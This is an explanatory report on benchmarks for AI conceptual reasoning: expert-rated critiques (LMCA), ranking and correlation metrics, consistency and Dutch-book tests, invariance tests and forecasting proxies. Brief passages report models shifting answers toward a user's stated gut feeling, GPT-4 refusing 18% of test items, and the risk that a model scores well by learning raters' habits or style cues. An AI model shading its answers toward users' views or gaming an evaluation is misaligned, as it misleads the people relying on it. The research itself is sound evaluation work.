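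A critique's strength depends on its best argument. A critique with nine bad arguments and one that refutes the position is as damaging to the position as the good argument alone, and the bad ones lower its correctness instead. A critique gets no credit for a complaint that could be made about any text, such as that the position fails to justify its claims, and little or none for a point that anyone holding the position would already have considered. If a position is ambiguous, the rater judges the critique mainly against the plausible reading on which it does worst.

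Another careful reader might make some of these choices differently. For example, the rule about ambiguity favours the position over its critic, so a model that reads ambiguous texts more generously to the critic will lose points even if its reasoning is sound. A high score therefore means that the critique is good by this rubric, not necessarily by every reasonable standard.

Centrality and strength often can't be separated. Suppose someone writes a critique objecting that approval voting, in which voters may back as many candidates as they like, fails a criterion that every voting system should meet. Suppose also that it does fail the criterion, but that the criterion doesn't matter much. One rater reads the objection as claiming that approval voting lacks something important. That would be serious if true, but the critique doesn't establish it, so she gives 0.9 for centrality and 0.1 for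 strength. Another rater reads the objection as claiming only that approval voting fails this criterion. The critique proves this, but it hardly matters, so he gives 0.1 for centrality and 0.9 for strength.

The two raters are 0.8 apart on both dimensions, but each rater's two scores multiply to 0.09, so they agree completely about how much the critique damages the position. This product estimates how far the critique refutes the position as a whole. Raters use it as the starting point for the overall score, then adjust for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation in a muddled and mistaken text might get only 0.5 overall.

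### An expert's zero and a model's 0.9

A capable model can be far from the experts, as the weak critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument shows. The experts scored this critique between 0 and 0.05 overall because it mistakes a premise about what she believes for a moral claim.

Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, gave the critique 0.9. Its written reasoning included the fact that the premise describes what someone believes. This fact defeats the critique, but the model did not draw that conclusion. Instead, it wrote that the belief has moral content, called this a well-known fallacy, and praised the critique for exposing it. This was one of the model's largest errors in the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider the pattern fairly typical of model failures, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

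### Turning ratings into a score for a model

The simplest way to compare a model's ratings with an expert's is to average the squared differences between them, but this rewards hedging. Suppose every expert rating were either 0 or 1, and a model chose the correct one 80% of the time. If it answered with 0s and 1s, its mean squared error would be 0.20. If it replaced these with 0.2 and 0.8, the error would fall to 0.16, although its ratings would be no better at separating good arguments from bad ones. The actual overall ratings average a little over 0.3, and only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique that average.

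To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues use a measure based on order, the weighted pairwise ranking error rate, which compares critiques of the same position two at a time. If the model puts a pair in the same order as the expert, the loss is 0. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between the expert's two overall scores, and if it ties them, the loss is half that difference. They average the losses over the pairs for each position and then over positions.

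For example, suppose an expert gives three critiques of one position 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair | Expert's scores | Model's scores | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.4 |
| First and third | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 |

The model gets one pair wrong, so its loss on this position is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. Without the weighting, the loss would be 1/3, even if the expert had scored the first two critiques 0.51 and 0.50. A difference that small is probably noise, and with the weighting it adds almost nothing to the loss.

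*ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests built from older argument datasets, also turns scores into comparisons. In one of those datasets, it pairs each argument with another on the same topic and labels the one people scored higher as better. The label doesn't record how far apart the scores were, so small and large differences count the same.

People could also make the comparisons themselves, as in some of the IBM datasets. They then don't have to decide what a score of 0.6 means, but the work grows quickly when a position has many critiques, because rating ten critiques takes ten judgments and comparing every pair takes 45. Comparisons also don't show whether the better of two critiques is any good, and anyone who wants a model to write strong critiques needs to know that.

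On the ranking measure, random scores had an average loss of 0.173. GPT-5 did best, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. The 95% margins of error were about 0.02, so the order of these three could be due to chance. GPT-4o scored 0.146, and a few small models did no better than random. Within each company, newer and larger models generally did better.

That ordering is some evidence that the ratings measure something real, since arbitrary ratings would not favour better models so consistently. But it also closely resembles the order on general benchmarks, so the scores are only limited evidence about a separate ability to reason philosophically.

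The paper's other measure uses the absolute scores on all seven dimensions. In the formula below, a "gap" is the absolute difference between the expert's score and the model's.

Loss = 0.5 × overall gap + 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity gap + 0.1 × correctness gap + 0.05 × dead weight gap + 0.05 × single issue gap

If the expert rated the critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity gaps count, each with half the weight. A rater who can't tell what a critique means has little basis for scoring its strength.

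On the Aunt Dahlia critique, Cooper and Claude Opus 4 differed by 0.9 on the overall score, by 0.9 on the product of centrality and strength, and by 1 on correctness. They agreed on everything else. The three differences add 0.45, 0.18 and 0.10 to the loss, for a total of 0.73, about three times the model's average loss of 0.242.

Which model does better can depend on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques much better than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, with a loss of 0.118 against 0.174, but did slightly worse on the absolute measure, at 0.375 against 0.358. That is possibly because its scores were consistently too high or too low, which doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking measure is more useful for choosing a model to pick the best of several critiques, and the absolute measure is needed when the model's scores have to match experts' scores.

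LMCA scores published since August 2026 use neither. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the current score as the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. This correlation measures how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together along a straight line. In the three-critique example it is about 0.76, which gives a score of about 76. Halving all the model's ratings, or adding 0.1 to each, would not change the correlation, so a model no longer loses points for being generally harsh or generous.

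The correlation also uses every critique, including any that is the only critique of its position. But it mixes comparisons within a position with comparisons between positions. If some positions received mostly poor critiques, a model could raise its correlation by learning which positions those were.

### How closely the experts agree

A model's distance from the experts is easier to interpret if we also know how much the experts' ratings differ from each other. Three people had each rated more than 100 of the critiques that Cooper rated. Cooper and colleagues used the absolute measure to score these people's ratings against her first ratings, as they would score a model's.

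| Second rater | Critiques | Rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three came closer to Cooper's ratings than the best model of the time, although for Kastner the margins of error overlap. The gap was not large, and much of GPT-5's loss was about what one would expect from a second expert.

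The set of 52 critiques that four to six people rated and then discussed gives a better idea of how much of this is noise. Before the discussion, individual raters' scores differed from the group's average final rating by between 0.081 and 0.127 on average. Afterwards they differed by between 0.058 and 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5.

Discussion may not account for all of the improvement. Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings before she saw anyone else's, and this alone brought her from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult model judges' ratings while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with checking again. Her first ratings are probably the most typical of the dataset as a whole, because she didn't know which critiques were in the test, while the others usually did and may have taken more care.

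Most scores in the dataset never went through anything like eight hours of discussion. If the group's final average is treated as correct, a rater who always gave it would still have a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.079 against her checked ratings. GPT-5's loss against the first ratings was 0.206, so a large part of the apparent model error came from errors in those first ratings. Rechecking the ratings would make the dataset better at telling strong models apart.

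Agreement after discussion can make a group's ratings seem more reliable than they are, because people who have talked for hours may adopt each other's assumptions. Requiring raters to give a reason for every change doesn't prevent this, since they can all accept the same wrong reason.

Many of the large initial gaps between raters' scores arose because the raters had read the text differently or had different ideas of how much detail a critique needs to refute something. Large gaps on correctness often arose because someone had misjudged by eye what proportion of the statements were true, and these were easy to fix. Raters also disagreed about how much credit to give when a model's critique made a correct point but then elaborated on it in a way that suggested the point was an accident.

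Agreement was also worse in the middle of the scale. When two people gave strengths of 0.01 and 0.1, they could usually identify what they disagreed about. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, their ratings sometimes differed by up to 0.3 for no concrete reason they could find. So if a model separates 0.55 from 0.45 exactly as the expert did, the match is probably due to chance.

### The 2026 release and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

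The dataset has grown since the paper, which used 951 critiques. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The paper's results can't be compared directly with scores on the larger set, especially since the paper reports losses, where lower is better, and the newer scores are correlations, where higher is better.

LMCA now makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced in collaboration with Anthropic. ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's probabilities and preferences are consistent with each other, makes up 20%. The other 20% is DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about decision theory. An index score of 0 corresponds to random guessing, and 100 to the highest possible score on every part.

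Nobody should expect a model to reach 100, because the human ratings in LMCA are noisy. From the agreement between raters, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect judgement would score about 85 on LMCA. It could score 100, or very nearly, on each of the other two. The ceiling for the index is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 51 + 20 + 20 = 91.

The best model as of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 (95% margin ± 2.1), leaving a gap of about 17 points. Little of the remaining progress can come from DTBench, because Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of its questions correctly. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate in about August 2027, and they plan to add new benchmarks and retire saturated ones.

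Anthropic was involved, and its own model leads the index. This is only a weak reason to suspect bias, because an OpenAI model came first in the 2025 paper, which an Anthropic researcher also co-wrote.

The ceiling is less certain than the calculation implies, because it depends on how well this particular group of raters agreed. Every 5 points of error in the LMCA estimate moves the ceiling for the index by 3. A model could also exceed the ceiling by learning to predict the raters' habits, including their mistakes. It would then score above 85 without judging arguments any better than a model at 85.

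### What could distort the scores

A model could match many of the ratings by learning one person's habits. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 release. The release has only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques, more than half, have a single rating, nearly always hers. Her ratings are not unusual compared with her colleagues' ratings of the same critiques, but the whole group could share a taste.

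She rechecked the ratings on which she and the strongest models differed most. This is an efficient way to find slips, but it misses any mistake that she and the models share, and every correction it prompts is likely to bring the ratings closer to the models' answers. Rechecking some items chosen at random would show how much this matters.

Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could also score well by noticing differences in style and ignoring the arguments. Models wrote a disproportionate number of the weak critiques, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong.

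*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up from the same project, examined 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by models and 42 by people. Before any training on the ratings, Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized model, gave 29% of the model-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. This is some evidence that it did not mark critiques down for signs of machine authorship. If anything, it overrated fluent machine prose. But the researchers had deliberately included some critiques that model judges overrated, which may account for part of the difference.

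The same follow-up found that ratings hardly changed when the critiques were reworded, so the model probably wasn't relying on particular phrases. It could still have relied on cues that survive rewording, and the length of a critique may well be one of them. The risk is greatest for a model trained on the ratings, because training would reward it for finding any such cue.

A shortage of varied critiques weakens the ranking measure. In the 2025 version, 163 of the 442 positions had only one rated critique and so provided no pairs. Many others had only bad critiques, where the differences are too small to reveal much. Adding more weak critiques can make the measure worse. Suppose a position has one critique that deserves 0.9 and one that deserves 0, and a model puts them in the wrong order. Its loss is 0.9. If there are nine worthless critiques instead of one, and the model still ranks the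 good one last, it gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong and its loss is only 0.18, a fifth as large, even though the mistake is at least as bad.

Scores also depend on the instructions a model receives. For the ranking results in the paper, models received only the part of the rubric about the overall score, while the human raters had pages of rules on issues such as ambiguity and generic complaints. Some of the models' errors may come from lacking those rules.

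Outside researchers have run into the same problem. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used 763 human-written critiques from LMCA to check whether a kind of training affected models' judgement of arguments. The prompt that asks for all seven scores isn't public, so the researchers wrote their own, and they warn that their losses can't be compared with the published ones. They compare each model only with itself before and after training. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, one model ran out of space in the middle of its reasoning on most critiques, so they retested it with a higher limit on a smaller set.

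LMCA's topics may not match its purpose. Cooper and colleagues want models to help with AI safety and related strategy, but only a small minority of the items in v0.1 were about AI safety or decision theory, according to the release note, though the group planned to add more. Until researchers compare scores by topic, a good overall LMCA score is only indirect evidence of how well a model performs in those areas.

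LMCA scores in the index measure how well a model judges existing critiques. People can judge arguments well and still struggle to think of their own, and the same may be true of models. To test this with the dataset, one model writes a new critique of a position, and a second model rates it after reading the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the index, where a model's score for writing arguments would depend on another model's judgement.

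## Testing whether a model's judgements fit together

Every LMCA score depends on an expert who has already rated the argument. Consistency tests don't need these ratings, because some sets of answers can't all be right, whatever the truth is. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.55 that fish feel pain and, in a separate conversation, 0.60 both that fish feel pain and that farming them is wrong. The second claim can't be true unless the first is, so it can't be more probable. An evaluator can tell that at least one of these probabilities should change without knowing anything about fish.

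People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, often because the extra detail makes a claim sound more plausible.

### Rules that answers should obey

A set of answers is coherent if someone could hold all of them at once without contradiction. The main rules, or constraints, are simple.

| Constraint | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.7 that people have free will, 0.5 that they do not |
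| Conjunction | "A and B" is no more probable than A, and no more probable than B | 0.55 that fish feel pain, 0.60 that they do and farming them is wrong |
| Implication | If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A | 0.6 that octopuses are conscious, 0.5 that some animal without a backbone is |
| Conditional probability | The probability of A, times the probability of B if A is true, equals the probability of "A and B" | 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, where the last should be 0.3 |
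| Transitive preferences | Anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z | A preference for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X |

Someone with the preferences in the last row can lose money by trading. If they hold Z, they will pay a cent to swap it for Y, another cent to swap Y for X, and a third to swap X for Z, which leaves them with Z again and three cents poorer. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, dispute even this rule, arguing that "better than" is not always transitive.

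To run a test, an evaluator writes a set of linked questions or has a model write them. The model under test answers each one in a fresh context, where it can't see the other questions or its answers to them. The evaluator then measures how far the answers break the rule.

Asking each question in a fresh context matters a great deal. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, for the probabilities of 14 linked events concerning a stock's return on the next day. Its answers were incoherent when each question was asked separately, but the incoherence fell almost to the level rounding would produce when all 14 were in a single prompt. A model given all the questions together can make its probabilities consistent, but most users ask one question at a time.

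### A Dutch book

Exact coherence is too strict a test. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate the probabilities that models assigned to statements. In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.206% of the cases satisfied all four of the paper's constraints exactly. Evaluators therefore need to measure how badly a set of answers violates the constraints, on a scale that works for every constraint.

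Betting provides such a scale. In this hypothetical setup, the model will buy or sell, at its stated probability, a ticket that pays 1 if a claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a trader a profit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists.

In the fish example, A is the claim that fish feel pain and B is the claim that farming them is wrong. The trader sells the model a ticket on "A and B" for 0.60 and buys one on A from it for 0.55, so the trader is 0.05 ahead before either ticket pays out.

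| What is true | Trader pays on "A and B" | Trader receives on A | Trader's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| A but not B | 0 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Not A | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The trader gains at least 0.05 in every row. Nobody could ever settle these bets, because nobody can look up whether farming fish is wrong. The measurement still works because it only needs the list of possible outcomes.

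Andrews and Sarkar's measure is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee when the stakes add up to at most 1. If pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the trader's stake on it (negative for a bet against), and wᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Guaranteed profit = the maximum, over all stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum, over all possible outcomes, of Σ bᵢ(wᵢ − pᵢ).

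A computer can find the best stakes by linear programming. In the fish example, staking half a unit on each ticket gives a profit of 0.025. This is also the smallest change that would make the answers coherent, since raising the first probability by 0.025 and lowering the second by the same amount brings both to 0.575. The profit from the best stakes always equals this smallest change. A profit of 0.2 therefore means that every coherent set of probabilities differs from at least one of the model's answers by at least 0.2.

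Searching for the best bets over a whole set of questions catches errors that simpler checks miss. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. These satisfy the implication rule, because the combined event is more probable than either part, but the parts add up to only 0.7833 when they should add up to 0.8167. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the combination gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does.

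### From chess engines to forecasts

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such tests for tasks where models may become better than people, so that people can no longer mark the answers. They found inconsistencies between answers that might each look reasonable alone. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse over time, although a record can't get worse. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

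*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) then applied the betting argument to language models. It reported that ChatGPT failed to recognise when sentences meant the same thing, which made it open to Dutch books.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the approach for forecasting. They took questions from prediction sites and news articles and had GPT-4o combine them into linked sets under ten constraints. To avoid absurd pairings, a model rated how relevant the combined questions were to each other. A second model call rejected sets whose questions were not really linked. Most forecasting systems answered 5,000 sets, one question at a time.

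They also priced the answers differently from Andrews and Sarkar, using a logarithmic rule that gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation add up to 1.1, while 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs are off by 0.1. Under the logarithmic rule, the first pair gives a profit of about 0.01 and the second about 0.057. This makes sense, because going from 1% to 11% is a much bigger change of mind than going from 50% to 60%.

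Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if the model's answers were at least as inconsistent as giving the same event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. On questions from prediction sites, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 56% of the paraphrase checks and 27% of the implication checks.

Because the forecast events had already happened, Paleka and colleagues could test whether inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Violations of the conditional probability rule correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from prediction sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions, forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more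 accurate.

Part of this relationship exists because more capable models do better at both tasks. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined results of all ten consistency checks correlated with Brier scores at 0.62 and 0.49 using the betting measure, and at 0.85 and 0.66 using an alternative measure that allows for random variation. Consistency therefore seems to predict accuracy somewhat better than general knowledge does, but Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited selection of forecasters.

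### ACCoRD

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), one of the three parts of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, is among the few tests of this kind that use conceptual questions. Cooper and colleagues had models generate close to 14,000 constraints of 18 types and ran them through an automated checker. For each constraint, the model being tested gives probabilities or orders its preferences. In one that resembles the fish example, one instance of a model gives the probability of A and another gives the probability of "A and B".

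The researchers checked and approved 567 of these constraints by hand, about 4% of the total, and only those count towards the index. Checking by hand is especially useful here because people can disagree about how conceptual claims are related. For example, compatibilists, who are common among philosophers, think "people have free will" and "prior causes determine every choice" can both be true, though the two claims may look incompatible. A model that gives 0.6 to the first and 0.7 to the second is inconsistent only if compatibilism is false, so a generated constraint that treated the claims as incompatible would penalise a respectable view.

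As of August 2026, the best models were still well short of perfect consistency, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would approach it. Refusals make it harder to compare models over time. GPT-4 refused to give full answers to 18% of the items, so its score covers only part of the test, and the refused items may not have been typical.

Cooper and colleagues treat a failure on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust the model's reasoning on that set by default. That is reasonable, since someone relying on the answers would not know which to believe. But the failure doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the fish example, the model may have underestimated the evidence that fish feel pain, or it may have rated the longer claim too highly.

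### Larger models are not always more consistent

On LMCA, newer and larger models from the same company generally did better, but consistency is less closely related to size and age. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent, with an average guaranteed profit of about 0.002, even though the others included the much newer Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least consistent, with an average of about 0.2.

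This ranking comes from one narrow task, and Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that it holds with other prompts. They chose GPT-OSS-120B for their detailed experiments because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials on other data. They ran each model with its provider's default reasoning setting, so some of the differences between models may reflect how much computation each used before answering.

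The same models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profits differed by a factor of about 100. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some models were trained on data from after the forecast dates, which may have improved their accuracy.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) compared three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model judged the same claims in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. A trader who bet on the differences between the formats would have made an average profit of 0.151 against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.021 against the 3-billion model, and 0.064 against the 7-billion model. The largest model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but very inconsistent about which of two mountains was higher or which of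 two rivers was longer.

These models are small by current standards, and Dragonevskiy made this comparison only after the measure chosen in advance had shown very little incoherence. The comparison is a reason to doubt that size alone guarantees consistency, but it is not strong evidence about frontier models. *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (2025), an earlier paper on a related question, similarly found that more sophisticated models were more prone to human reasoning fallacies.

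### Changes that should not matter

In an invariance test, an evaluator changes a detail that shouldn't affect the model's answer and checks whether the answer stays the same. Evaluators commonly vary the wording, the order of the options, the framing, and any opinion the user expresses.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested whether models give the same probability to two statements that mean the same thing. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, if a sentence can support, contradict or be neutral towards another, "the label is not *neutral*" means the same as "the label is either *support* or *contradict*". The probabilities for such pairs differed by an average of 0.060 for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and 0.106 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model.

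To test for order effects, an evaluator can ask whether X is better than Y and then whether Y is better than X. A model that always favours the option it reads first will contradict itself. Researchers studying something else often try to cancel out this effect. Li and colleagues presented the three labels in all six possible orders. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question about two stocks twice, swapping their order the second time, and averaged the results.

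Framing can affect decisions as well as stated beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gave models a probability threshold for acting and presented supposedly equivalent decisions in different ways. The probability at which weaker models acted changed with the framing. The strongest model followed the instructions most closely, so greater ability did go with greater consistency on this test.

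Andrews and Sarkar tested the effect of users' remarks by adding one of seven short notes to the prompt. In one note, the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. This note and one expressing optimism about the stock increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence most. Notes that mentioned a phone battery at 70% or drinking coffee that morning also increased it. Across the experiments, irrelevant details could increase incoherence about tenfold.

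A plausible explanation for the gut feeling's effect is that it pulled every answer towards 70%. If a model moves its probabilities for both "the stock will rise" and "the stock will not rise" towards 70%, they add up to more than 100%. Coherence tests can therefore reveal that a model is shifting its answers towards users' views even when nobody knows what it should have answered.

A model can be right to change its answer in response to a user's opinion. If a marine biologist tells the model that fish probably feel pain, this is some evidence that they do. An invariance test works only if the change to the prompt carries no information about the question, so an uninformed guess makes a better test than an expert's view.

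A feature of a text, such as its style, may also be informative in a model's training data but not when people use the model. Dragonevskiy gives a simplified example in which one author always asserts a claim, another always denies it, and their writing styles differ. Suppose the first author wrote 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is informal. If the model's probabilities were used as prices for bets on the claim, a trader could buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6 for a certain profit of 0.2. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the difference, because the model correctly predicts who wrote what. But a user who writes formally has provided no evidence about the claim.

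### Noise and bad measurement

A model's answers are often partly random, so two answers can conflict without any systematic fault in the reasoning. Suppose a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation each vary around 0.5, and add up to 1.1 on one occasion and 0.9 on another. Averaging many answers would remove this error, but it would not remove a systematic error that makes the probabilities add up to about 1.1 every time.

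To separate these cases, Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice. They used the differences between its answers to estimate how far the probabilities in a negation pair would be from adding up to 1 if a model were perfectly coherent but had the same random variation. The estimate was about 0.013, while Jev was off by 0.064, about five times as much. Jev's totals were also mostly too high, averaging 1.054. When Jev judged the three labels separately, their probabilities added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items.

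Noise explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence either. Andrews and Sarkar asked it the same questions five times, and 95% of its answers were identical every time. Averaging the five answers reduced the incoherence only slightly.

A stable error can still come from the way researchers obtain the model's answer. Li and colleagues used two methods to get Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for claims and their negations, which should add up to 1 for each pair. When they used the probability the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, the pairs added up to about 0.74 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model favoured "no" for both. When they asked the model to write down probabilities, the pairs added up to about 1.05. The errors went in opposite directions, so neither figure alone describes the model's judgement.

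Dragonevskiy had to discard a whole run because one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the recorded answers. Before attributing incoherence to bad reasoning, an evaluator should check that it is larger than the noise, that it persists when the answers are read in another way, and that the questions are linked.

### What coherent answers can hide

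A model's judgements can be coherent but wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are all 0 or 1 and fit together, so no trader can construct a Dutch book. Similarly, a model that treats it as certain that only humans can feel pain could answer every question about pain in fish, octopuses and pigs without contradicting itself.

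A model can also pass some consistency tests without taking a view. If it answers 0.5 to every question, it satisfies the negation rule, gives the same answer however a question is worded, and never gives a claim a lower probability than something that implies it. Evaluators can catch this by using a mixture of constraints, because the same model fails others. When exactly one of three labels applies, its probabilities for them add up to 1.5 instead of 1. It also gives "A and B" a probability of 0.5, when the conditional probability rule requires 0.25 (0.5 for A times 0.5 for B given A).

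High confidence can also make a model's judgements look consistent. A model that assigns a probability of nearly 1 to every claim satisfies the paraphrase and conjunction rules without any reasoning. Dragonevskiy found that the two larger versions of Qwen2.5 were nearly certain of almost every claim, including claims about fictional entities, for which about 0.5 would have been appropriate. Some of the apparent improvement with size therefore came from greater confidence.

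Consistency tests compare a model's answers only with each other, so they can't find a mistake that all the answers share. Suppose a model underestimates the evidence for pain in every animal that can't cry out. It will give too low a probability to both "fish feel pain" and "fish feel pain and farming them is wrong", but it can still correctly rate the first as at least as probable as the second. Similarly, a model that ranks arguments purely by length will have transitive preferences.

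Dragonevskiy extends earlier work on forecasting to show that moving a set of incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set reduces their total squared error, whatever the truth is. In the fish example, changing both 0.55 and 0.60 to 0.575 reduces this error by at least 0.00125. But if fish don't feel pain, the error falls only from 0.6625 to 0.66125, so the answers are almost as wrong as before.

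The benefits in experiments have been equally limited. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to fit related questions. Its forecasts became more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent under other rules or more accurate. Dragonevskiy adjusted the raw answers of the smallest Qwen2.5 model in a similar way. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of paraphrases, where forcing two answers to agree sometimes pulled the better one towards the worse.

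## Using questions whose answers can be checked

A coherent model can still be wrong, and evaluators can't check its view of a moral theory against the truth. But they can test the model on questions that have checkable answers and seem to need similar reasoning, then treat its score as evidence of how well it handles the questions they can't check. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the grading is reliable and whether skill on the checkable questions carries over to the others.

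Forecasting is the most developed proxy of this kind. Someone predicting in January whether a government will fall by April has incomplete evidence, considerations on both sides and no procedure that yields the answer, but anyone can check the prediction in May.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.8 gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.5 gets 0.25 either way.

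The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. The table shows this for an event with a true chance of 80%.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Accuracy, the share of events that a forecaster puts on the right side of 50%, is not a proper scoring rule. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score, so forecasters have no reason to state their honest probabilities.

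To measure calibration, evaluators group forecasts with similar probabilities and compare each group's probability with the share of its events that happened. But calibration alone can favour an uninformative forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal election among 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is worse calibrated, because 20% of the favourites win instead of the predicted 10%, but the forecast is clearly more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, with about 0.0085 for the second forecaster and 0.0099 for the first.

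The Brier score also has a weakness, because its average depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose half the questions are coin-flips and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and none about the coin-flips averages 0.125. Another forecaster has no insight into the rare events but lowers the average score on the coin-flips from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster averages about 0.10 overall and looks better. A Brier score therefore means little without a comparison on the same questions.

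### Past-casting and its leaks

The cleanest test is to collect forecasts now and wait for the outcomes, but this can take months or years. Researchers often use past-casting, also called backtesting, instead. They ask a model about events that happened after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. They can score these forecasts immediately, but the test is valid only if the model has had no access to information about the outcomes.

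Keeping later information out is difficult. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no information about any meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

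A model that can search the web may also find later information, even if the search has a date limit. For example, a search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. That date had no strong connection with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021, so the search engine presumably used later data to rank old pages.

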